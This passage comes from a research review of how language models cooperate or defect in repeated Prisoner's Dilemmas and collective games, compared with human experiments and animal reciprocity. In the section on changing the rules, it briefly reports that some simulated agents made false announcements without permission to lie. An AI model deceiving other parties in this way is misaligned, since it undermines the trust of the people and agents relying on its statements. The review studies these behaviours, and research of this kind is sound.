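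The models' stated reasons fit the differences in their play. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify about 3,200 of these reasons. Gemini referred to the length of the match about 95 percent of the time and OpenAI's models 76 percent. In one rare case where Gemini cooperated despite the 75 percent chance of ending, it had calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure is 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such mistakes as evidence that the written reasoning determines the move. That is plausible, since the model writes its reasons first, but the reasons and the move would also match if the same underlying tendency produced both. A direct test would be to edit the reasons and ask for a new move, as Fish and colleagues did with their sellers' notes.

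A much larger study suggests that a company's models behave differently from one generation to the next. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models from seven companies and 826,990 decisions in 38 games. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 56.8 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano 1.5 percent. Gemini cooperated until round 9 and defected in round 10. OpenAI's small models thus went from cooperating even when this got them eliminated from the tournament to hardly cooperating at all. The game may explain part of the change, because these players could see which round was last, whereas Payne and Alloui-Cros ended their matches at random.

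### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each kind for each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game. The self-critique prompt also asked the model to list the flaws in its strategy and rewrite it. The prose prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation without game theory terms, and explained the game only when asking the model to adapt its plan to it. GPT-4o turned all the strategies into Python programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds.

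The neutral strategies are the best indication of what the models do when nobody asks for a particular attitude. They were hardly distinguishable from the cooperative strategies, and both usually began by cooperating and then behaved much like Tit for Tat. Willis and colleagues suggest that training the models to follow human values may have made them cooperative. The models may also simply have learned that Tit for Tat does well.

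The researchers then used a Moran process, in which successful players gain copies, to see which attitude would take over a population of 12. Each player drew a random strategy with its attitude for each match. When four players started with each attitude and there was no noise, the aggressive attitude took over in 4 to 19 percent of runs, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, it took over in 66 percent of the runs that used GPT-4o's default strategies. These results reflect each attitude's average payoff per round.

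| GPT-4o, default prompt | Aggressive player earns | Cooperative player earns | Neutral player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against an aggressive opponent | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Against a cooperative opponent | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Against a neutral opponent | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

At the start, an aggressive player faces seven aggressive opponents, two cooperative ones and two neutral ones. Its payoffs total 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.37. A cooperative player's payoffs total 8 × 1.55 + 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.38. Neither has an advantage, so the aggressive attitude took over about as often as expected from its starting share of 67 percent. If a cooperative player replaced one of the aggressive ones, each cooperative player would get 22.83 and each aggressive player 21.65. The result for this model therefore depends heavily on the starting mix.

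Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running each simulation 500 times. The table shows the range across the twelve combinations of four models and three prompts. In the simulations with noise, each move had a 10 percent chance of being flipped.

| Starting population | Aggressive share at the start | Aggressive takeovers without noise | Aggressive takeovers with noise |
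|---|---|---|---|
| Four of each attitude | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
| Eight aggressive, two cooperative, two neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

With equal numbers and no noise, the cooperative attitude took over most often in ten of the twelve cases, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. Without noise, even an aggressive majority took over less often than its starting share of 67 percent. With noise, it exceeded that share in three cases, at 77, 73 and 70 percent. Zúñiga Bolívar counts only the first two, and the third is close enough to 67 percent that the difference could be chance.

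Noise increased aggressive takeovers for every starting population, probably because strategies resembling Tit for Tat do badly when accidents happen, as they did in the noisy tournaments. In the original study, pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 points a round without noise and 2.07 with it, compared with the 2.25 that two plain Tit for Tat players would have averaged with noise. The prose prompt raised the score with noise to 2.51, perhaps because its description of a negotiation made it easier to allow for misunderstandings.

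Self-critique narrowed the payoff gap between aggressive and cooperative strategies. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the aggressive strategies' average payoff rose from 61 to 91 percent of the cooperative strategies' average. This percentage also rose for the other three models, with the smallest increase for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 81 to 93 percent. Both studies warn that asking models to improve their strategies could help aggressive agents spread. Claude's results seem to support this warning. An aggressive majority took over in 59 percent of noiseless runs after self-critique, compared with 12 percent with the default prompt.

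But Claude's aggressive strategies were also much less aggressive after self-critique. The gap between the cooperation rates of its cooperative and aggressive strategies fell from 56 percentage points to 16. Aggressive strategies playing each other earned 1.00 point a round with the default prompt and 2.43 after self-critique. A takeover by these strategies would leave a population that cooperates most of the time. The case with 77 percent takeovers, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the prose prompt, is more worrying. Without noise, its aggressive strategies earned 1.80 points a round against cooperative ones, which earned only 0.99. Its aggressive strategies earned just 1.29 when playing each other.

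These takeover rates show which instruction would spread if owners copied whatever had worked for others. They do not show how often the models choose to be aggressive, because the researchers told them to be. The comparison between companies is also uncertain. Each company's model turned its own strategies into code, so differences in programming could look like differences in attitude. Google's two models also differed markedly from each other. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four, but GPT-5 Nano, also a small OpenAI model, hardly cooperated when asked for single moves.

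### Reciting Tit for Tat

The text used to train language models includes many accounts of Axelrod's tournaments. A model that cooperates and then reciprocates may be repeating advice from these accounts without working out which strategy would score best. If so, its behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma is weak evidence of how it would act in a conflict it did not recognise from its training.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory cannot explain their results, because the opponents were unfamiliar, the matches ended at random, and models presumably trained on the same literature played differently. The first two points are weak because Tit for Tat is a rule for playing unfamiliar opponents in matches of uncertain length, so a model could do well by following it from memory. When Gemini miscalculated the length of the match, its stated reasons included the success of Tit for Tat. The third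 point shows that the models do not all apply the same lesson, but they could still be applying lessons from memory.

A better test changes the game so that the remembered advice no longer fits. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) swapped the consequences of the two moves, so that "defect" benefited both players and "cooperate" exploited the other player. Ong ran each version 20 times with GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, a smaller open model, and recorded only the first move.

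When the prompt named the game, both models chose "cooperate" every time, before and after the swap. A selfish player might also choose "cooperate" after the swap, because it then earned more in a single round. But the models recommended Tit for Tat and mutual cooperation in their explanations, so they were responding to the word "cooperate" rather than the payoffs. When Ong called the moves X and Y and removed the prisoners from the story, both models usually changed their choice after the swap. Step-by-step reasoning did not always help. In a version that left out the game's name but kept the prisoners and the original words, GPT-4o switched moves in 70 percent of runs without reasoning and in 35 percent with it. When it reasoned, it identified the game as a Prisoner's Dilemma and then misread the payoffs.

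Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the clues one at a time. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself and gave its moves without reasoning. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

| Version of the game | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
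| Name removed, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated as long as the moves were called Cooperate and Defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also converted the activity in each layer of the smallest model into a provisional answer. They found that this answer swung sharply towards cooperation in the late layers when the prompt used those names, but not when it called the moves Circle and Square.

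In six randomly generated social dilemmas with neutral labels, the three larger models cooperated in at most 39 percent of rounds. Across 48 random games of various kinds, Qwen2.5 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42 percent and Llama 3 70B in none, so the low cooperation without familiar words does not mean that the models were skilled at selfish play. In the named game, Llama 3 70B defected almost constantly once the researchers asked it to think step by step.

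Other changes that should make no difference also affect play. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the players' incentives unchanged, yet *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports worse outcomes when the payoffs were a tenth of their usual size. Models that did better in English tended to do worse in Vietnamese, and vice versa.

However, recitation triggered by familiar words can't be the whole explanation. Akata and colleagues labelled the moves F and J from the start, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving under nearly all their changes to the labels, the order of the options, the units and the story. Claude Opus 4.6 reached its 71.5 percent cooperation rate with randomly assigned abstract labels. Even with neutral labels, though, a capable model could recognise the game from its payoffs. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large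 Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that called the moves blue and yellow and never named the game, but the prompt still explained what each combination of colours would earn.

Results can still be informative when a model recognises the game. If a model working as a negotiator notices that it is in a repeated dilemma and applies Tit for Tat, its partner benefits whether the model derived the rule or remembered it. Willis and colleagues found that models drew on game theory even when the prose prompt avoided its terms. A forecast depends on whether the model will also do this in its actual work, where nobody labels the options "cooperate" and "defect".

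The setting of a game can affect how readily language models defect or write aggressive strategies. Willis and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for academic researchers deciding whether to share their findings, but wrote one for a similar situation in commercial engineering. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), models mostly defected in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between a cyber attacker and a defender.

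## Language models in groups and imitating populations

In a two-player game, a player can retaliate directly against a defector, but in a larger group that shares a single outcome, a player who stops cooperating hurts everyone, and the remaining cooperators may then stop too. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside the laboratory, in which programs collecting training data for language models competed to download from small code-hosting websites and took some of the sites down.

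Their study uses three games, each lasting 20 rounds. Players cooperate or defect, and afterwards learn only how many of the others cooperated, not which ones.

In the public goods game, each player has 1 point per round to keep or contribute. The contributions double, and everyone gets an equal share, including players who contributed nothing. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and players who don't contribute keep their own point whether or not the group reaches that threshold. In the common-resource game, players harvest a shared stock. If they all hold back, it regrows completely, but if they all harvest intensively, they destroy it in one round.

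In the public goods game with n players, a contributor gets back 2/n of its point. If it stops contributing, each of the others loses 2/n of a point, so one player's retaliation is barely noticeable in a large group. Suppose instead that everyone retaliates together, using a group version of Grim that contributes until anyone fails to. Steady cooperation earns each player 2 points a round, while a defector earns 3 − 2/n once and 1 point a round from then on. Cooperation is then an equilibrium if δ ≥ (n − 2)/(2n − 2).

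| Public goods game | 4 players | 64 players |
|---|---|---|
| What a contributor gets back from 1 point | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| What each other player loses if it stops | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Continuation probability that Grim needs | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Chance that none of the others always defects, if 5% of players do | 86% | 4% |

Large groups of Grim players need only a little more patience than small ones to sustain cooperation. But a single defector ends cooperation for everyone, and a large group will almost certainly contain one. A strategy that tolerates a few defectors avoids this, but then each player can gain by being one of those defectors. In this experiment the players also knew which round was the last, so standard theory predicts defection throughout the public goods game.

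### Copying the users who do best

Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write their strategies in advance as programs, as in the two-player study from the same line of research. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one, 9,216 in all. The prompts used four words for each attitude, including "altruistic" and "prosocial" for the collective one and "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for the selfish one.

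The researchers first ran every program against all possible histories of a four-player game lasting seven rounds. In the public goods game, the collective strategies from Claude and GPT cooperated in about two-thirds of cases, and Gemini's in 39 percent. Gemini's typical collective strategy cooperated only if all three other players had just cooperated, while Claude's and GPT's typically needed only about one. Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round, so groups made up entirely of these strategies still did well in the public goods game. Groups with a majority of GPT's selfish strategies earned almost the minimum.

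Group size alone did not prevent cooperation. In the common-resource game, groups using only the collective strategies of Claude or GPT did well at every size up to 256 players. Groups of 64 using Gemini's collective strategies reached only about half of the possible range.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. In each generation, every user's program played at least four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared scores with one other user and might copy that user's model and attitude. A higher score made a user only somewhat more likely to be copied. A user with the lowest possible score copied one with the highest 73 percent of the time, and a user copied someone with an equal score half the time. Occasionally a user switched at random. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs. Welfare is the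 group's total reward, scaled from 0 percent (the lowest possible total) to 100 percent (the highest).

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The 23 percent in the collective-risk game is no better than the results beside it. The worst outcome in that game is to fall one contribution short of the threshold, because every contribution is then wasted. A group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24 percent, so the users ended up slightly worse off than if they had all defected. In the common-resource game, 15 percent means that a group harvested about 2.4 times the original stock over 20 rounds, when it could have harvested 10.5 times that stock.

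Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because of group selection. Groups made up entirely of collective users score well, and other users copy their members. If half of all users are collective, a collective user's chance of being in such a group is one in eight when groups have four members and about one in nine quintillion when they have 64.

Lucky groupings are probably not the whole explanation. They should matter less when each user plays more games, but raising the number from four to sixteen hardly changed the results. A player in a group of four also gets back half of what it contributes, and its choice can decide whether the others continue to cooperate. Both effects almost vanish in a group of 64. The game doubled contributions at every group size, so part of the effect of size comes from a weaker incentive to contribute. The orchard experiment with added players had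 the same feature.

Stronger imitation made the collective attitude rarer in five of the six cases, but this did not always reduce the group's welfare. In the common-resource game with groups of four, the share of collective users fell from 56 to 12 percent, while welfare rose slightly, to 94 percent. Gemini's selfish strategies had become dominant, and in small groups these strategies conserved the resource.

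The users in this model care only about scores and can switch freely. Their agents cannot talk, recognise one another or rewrite their programs during a game. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast. Their scenario is still plausible, with many anonymous assistants using the same service and their owners adopting whatever setup works best for others.

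### Groups that can talk

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier simulation, GovSim, in which agents could communicate. Five copies of a model fished in a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken, and then talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons, so each agent could take 10 tons every month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remained, fishing ended. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, had the same mathematics.

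Most of the 15 models failed in every run, often in the first month. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53 percent of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 percent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 percent. Among the more successful models, agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22 percent more than agents that could. Adding a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate from 53 to 33 percent.

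One extra sentence helped many models. It told the agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, this made the resource last four months longer. The sentence supplies both a moral idea, asking what would happen if everyone did the same, and the answer to a calculation, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. The models they retested passed or failed as they had in the original study. GPT-4o mini, which they added, exhausted the lake in a month without the extra sentence but reached the maximum possible catch with it.

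Curvo and colleagues also replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish accumulates and the occupants must remove it, with the same mathematical structure. Of the 11 models tested on both versions, three preserved the lake in every run, but eight kept the house habitable. Llama 2 13B, which had emptied the lake in the first month, was one of the eight. Agents in the house discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake. The researchers suggest that the models had learned this from the way people share chores. If so, some of the failures at the lake happened partly because the setting was unfamiliar, and not only because the models couldn't work out long-term consequences.

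In mixed groups, four copies of DeepSeek-V3 persuaded one GPT-4o mini to fish less after its first large catch, and the lake survived all three runs. With two copies of GPT-4o mini, the lake survived only one run. A single careless partner could also undo a model's success with its own copies. Four copies of GPT-4 Turbo had caught the maximum without depleting the lake when they fished among themselves, but when one GPT-4o mini joined them, the lake collapsed within about four months.

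### Advice between generations and rivalry between teams

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models become more cooperative when successful agents pass on advice. In their donor game, one player can give something up so that another gains more than the first loses. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the better-scoring half of the agents survived in each of ten generations, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving the survivors' advice. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5.

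The difference may come from how the models rewrite strategies rather than from selection. Each new agent writes a new strategy, so a model that tends to make strategies slightly kinder each time would become more cooperative even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out. A comparison with randomly chosen survivors would separate the two effects.

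Rivalry between groups may also encourage cooperation. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six copies of a small model played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas under three conditions. In the first, each agent played for itself against all the others. In the second, the agents were split into two teams of three and played only their rivals. The third combined the two, so agents played both teammates and rivals. The prompts called the moves action A and action B. Two of the three models tested, Qwen3 and Phi-4, cooperated most in the combined condition, including in first rounds against unidentified opponents.

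Tonini and Galke see this as support for a theory that repeated dealings and group rivalry together produced human cooperation, but their design allows a simpler explanation. Agents in the combined condition had to maximise their team's score as well as their own, and six of the 15 matches were between teammates. Two teammates who cooperate earn their team 6 points a round, compared with 5 if one exploits the other, so following the instructions favours cooperation in those matches. An unidentified opponent in the combined condition also had a 40 percent chance of being a teammate, whereas in the second condition it never was.

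### Does greater ability help?

GovSim suggests that ability promotes cooperation. Piatti and colleagues tested the models on four reasoning tasks about the simulation, such as calculating a sustainable catch. Depending on the test, scores accounted for 69 to 92 percent of the variation in how long the resource lasted.

In public goods games, by contrast, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, become free-riders. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models had largely disappeared among newer models, because both kinds defected. They tested six models in four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game, each played once. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash nearly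 always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that newer non-reasoning models defect because developers now train all models on text containing earlier models' reasoning.

Reasoning models also differ from one another. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 agents in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50. Residents were happiest in a half-full block and disliked an emptier one more than a fuller one. Under the study's formula, an agent that moved from a block with 20 residents to one with 30 would raise its own satisfaction by 0.08 but lower everyone else's by a total of 1.36. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, tended to put themselves first, though less so when agents could post messages on a public board. Two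 others, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, consistently favoured the city as a whole.

Two differences between the experiments could explain much of this disagreement. The first is whether restraint benefits the agent itself. An agent that empties the lake destroys its own future catch, so understanding the game better gives even a selfish agent a reason to hold back, whereas in a dilemma played once it gives the agent a reason to defect. The second is the goal in the prompt. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, while Li and colleagues asked agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the city's. A more able model may simply be better at pursuing whichever goal it has. None of these studies varied ability while keeping everything else about the model the same, so the explanation remains untested.

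### Habit or response to incentives

Models can also cooperate without responding to the incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) reports 3,950 collective-risk games designed to test this. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p. A player who contributes a fair share of 20 in a successful group keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. Reaching the target is therefore better on average only if p is above 1/2.

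In groups of identical agents, four of the five models contributed close to 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero. Those contributions helped nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the group can explain them.

The researchers then replaced the prompt's moral language with neutral wording, which made little difference for most models. Adding a statement that only the agent's own final payoff mattered had a much larger effect. The table shows the average contribution per player.

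| Prompt and risk | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no risk | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| Own payoff stated, no risk | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |
| Own payoff stated, 10% risk | 19.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 36.7 |
| Own payoff stated, 90% risk | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 38.7 |

Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to the fair share at high risk. When asked separately which of two plans paid more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but they contributed almost the same amount regardless of the risk. A very cautious player might contribute that much even at a 10 percent risk, but caution would not explain why Qwen and Grok kept contributing large amounts after the group had already reached the target or could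 no longer reach it. Arithmetic errors may explain some of this, because the prompt listed past contributions without giving their total.

Although Huynh and colleagues tested only one model from each of five companies, with ten games per condition, their results weaken the case for treating cooperation among copies of a model as evidence that it is disposed to cooperate. Groups of Gemini agents reached the target every time in the original games, but almost every agent contributed 2 units a round, whatever the risk.

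### Changing the rules

If selfish models defect in a single round, designers can change the game so that cooperating is in the models' own interest. Tewolde and colleagues compared four such changes. Under repetition, the same players continued to another round with probability 0.8. Under reputation, each player met new partners every round and saw those partners' records. The other two were mediators and contracts, which the models proposed and voted on before playing.

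In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0. A mediator can cooperate for both players if both hand over their decision; if only one does, it defects for that player. Handing over the decision is then never worse than deciding alone. A contract can require anyone who defects on a cooperator to give the victim 2 points. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

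The table gives average results across the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
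| Reputation, with records of past partners' partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players can sustain cooperation under all of these rules. Where a rule relies on past or future rounds, players need enough information about the past and a high enough chance of further rounds. Defection by everyone also remains an equilibrium, so the large differences in the table come from how the models play. Reputation was the least effective rule, and the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. This weakness is serious because agents serving many users will often meet strangers.

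Mediators and contracts did better, but they depend on someone to enforce them. Two AI systems in a serious conflict may have no authority that both accept, and in that case the results for repetition are more relevant.

Other remedies rely on leaders or information. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) tests elected leaders in groups whose members have different dispositions. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can attack one another while using up a shared environment. Letting agents see their neighbours' resources led to more attacks but preserved more of the environment. Announcing future attacks lowered the risk of extinction without reducing conflict. Some agents made false announcements without permission to lie.

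### Who is compared with whom

Selection increased cooperation under Tewolde's rules, which made it in each player's interest to cooperate in games of only two or three players. It destroyed cooperation in Willis's groups of 64, where nothing rewarded an individual for cooperating.

Huynh and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on the range of agents whose scores people compare. They placed every pair of models in mixed groups of six and used the measured payoffs to simulate imitation. When the whole population was a single group, imitation favoured Qwen, which tended to contribute least. At a 90 percent risk, the groups that imitation produced reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, imitation instead favoured Gemini, which steadily contributed its fair share,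 at moderate and high risk. This change appeared with as few as seven or eight agents, but it did not hold when imitation was weak or when they removed some of the models.

Suppose, for example, that five Gemini agents pay their fair share and one Qwen agent pays until the last round and then stops, as Qwen usually did. The group misses its target by 2 units. At a 90 percent risk, Qwen can expect to keep 2.2 units and each Gemini agent 2.0, so anyone comparing scores only within this group would copy Qwen. But Qwen would have kept 20 units if it had made the last payment. Comparing scores across many groups reveals this loss, because agents in successful groups kept about 20 units.

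Comparing scores more widely encourages cooperation here because defecting brings disaster on the defector. Willis's users also compared scores across a large population. But a player in a group of 64 seldom changes the group's result by defecting, so the users had little reason to copy the cooperators.

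## Predictions compared with people, animals and history

Researchers cannot test repeated-game models on AI systems that do not exist yet, but they have spent decades comparing the models with the behavior of people and animals. Economists pay people to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and biologists have looked for Tit for Tat in fish, birds and mammals. Axelrod applied the theory to soldiers in the First World War.

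### People in the laboratory

In one of the earliest experiments with a random ending, in 1978, Roth and Murnighan raised the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9, and first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 percent. Their subjects played one repeated game per condition, against a computer program. Later experimenters let people play many repeated games in a row, usually with a new partner each time, and found that the continuation probability had a much larger effect.

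Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools this later work, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 papers, under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, which are equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| Repeated game | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
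| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to delta, but with experience people learn to defect when the game will probably end soon and cooperate when it will probably continue. By the seventh game, 49 percent opened with cooperation where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent where it could not. Dal Bó and Fréchette had already seen cooperation fall to low levels where it could not be an equilibrium in their own 2011 experiment.

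A random ending seems to increase cooperation even when it doesn't make games longer on average. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) compared randomly ending games with games that had a known last round but the same expected length. People cooperated significantly more when the ending was random. Evidence from other games is less consistent, since one public goods experiment found no such difference in contributions.

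People don't always cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium. Two experiments both used a delta of 0.875, and cooperation was risk dominant in both. With payoffs rescaled so that R is 3 and P is 1, T was about 3.7 and S about 0.3 in the first experiment, while T was 4 and S was −6 in the second. By the seventh game, 86 percent of people cooperated in the first round in the first experiment, compared with about a third in the second.

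The main difference between the two experiments is what a player loses by cooperating alone. One measure of this is the share of other players who must reciprocate before cooperating does better than defecting, calculated as it was earlier for a population of Tit for Tat and Always Defect. That share is 5 percent in the first experiment and 35 percent in the second. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only where conditions were very favourable by this kind of measure. A simple evolutionary model therefore helps to predict people's behaviour, although we cannot tell from the data whether this measure works better than a closely related one based on delta.

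Luck also affects whether people cooperate. People were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so, and about 6 points more likely after a game that happened to last 15 rounds than after one that lasted five. If a group starts close to the point where cooperating becomes worthwhile, a few early encounters could move it toward cooperation or away from it.

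Personal traits explain little about who cooperates. Where cooperation can be an equilibrium, the survey found no robust link between cooperation and risk aversion, patience, gender, training in economics or altruism. Generous people did cooperate more where the game gave them no selfish reason to. One study grouped people by intelligence test score. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but when delta was high, the higher-scoring group learned to cooperate more. At a lower delta there was no such difference. This is only one study, but it does not suggest that intelligence promotes cooperation regardless of the incentives.

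### The strategies people use

Identifying the strategies people follow is harder, because a match in which both players always cooperate fits Tit for Tat, Grim and Always Cooperate equally well. Researchers either estimate which mixture of strategies best fits the recorded moves or ask people to specify a strategy in advance. Across both methods, Always Defect, Grim and Tit for Tat together accounted for most behaviour in 15 of the 17 conditions that the survey compares.

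The next table comes from an experiment in which Dal Bó and Fréchette had people specify their strategies. The temptation to defect was large throughout. Grim was an equilibrium when delta was at least 0.72, and cooperation was risk dominant when delta was at least 0.82.

| Strategy | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 53% | 47% | 14% | 22% |
| Grim | 6% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
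| Tit for Tat | 5% | 10% | 39% | 25% |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 14% | 12% | 7% | 0% |
| Other | 22% | 21% | 23% | 47% |

Always Defect became much less common once cooperation was risk dominant, as the theory suggests. The choice among reciprocating strategies is less predictable. In another condition, with a delta of 0.75 and little temptation to defect, estimates from recorded moves put Tit for Tat at 55 percent and Grim at 2 percent. When people in a later experiment specified their strategies under the same payoffs and delta, 30 percent chose Tit for Tat and 35 percent chose Grim.

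Dal Bó and Pujals proved that win-stay lose-shift can resist invaders under some payoffs, but they acknowledge that experiments have given it little support. They suggest testing it in groups where most players already use it. Their theory rules out Grim as a robust strategy, yet Grim is one of the three strategies that people use most.

In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) let people choose any whole-number percentage as their chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which allows about 10 billion strategies. Most people built strategies with some randomness. Even so, about 30 percent built exactly Tit for Tat, Grim or Always Defect, another 25 percent came close, and people moved towards these three as they gained experience.

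The study also shows how much an estimate can depend on the list of strategies that researchers start with. Two earlier analyses of the same experimental data had reached different conclusions. One estimated that 55 percent of people played Tit for Tat, and the other that 90 percent played Semi-Grim, which cooperates with the same intermediate probability whichever player alone defected in the previous round. When Romero and Rosokha applied the second method to their own data, they estimated that Semi-Grim was one of the most popular strategies, even though none of their subjects had built it.

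### Tit for Tat in nature

In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton suggested that reciprocity like Tit for Tat could explain cooperation in a wide range of species, and that even bacteria could in principle use it. When Brosnan, Salwiczek and Bshary wrote *The interplay of cognition and cooperation*, they knew of no documented case in bacteria. Leimar and McNamara's *Game theory in biology* (2023) says that the 1981 paper offered no specific evidence for its biological examples and that firm evidence of reciprocity in animals is still rare.

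The best-known cases of reciprocity in animals are all disputed. Sticklebacks sometimes approach a predator in pairs, apparently to inspect it, and one experiment seemed to show them playing Tit for Tat. Critics doubt that the fish are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Pied flycatchers help neighbours drive predators away, and field experiments support reciprocity, but a bird that joins an attack already under way faces less risk and also benefits if the predator leaves. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry companions. Reciprocity may contribute, along with kinship and the choice of good partners, but Leimar and McNamara note that the bats' network of relationships looks nothing like a repeated two-player game.

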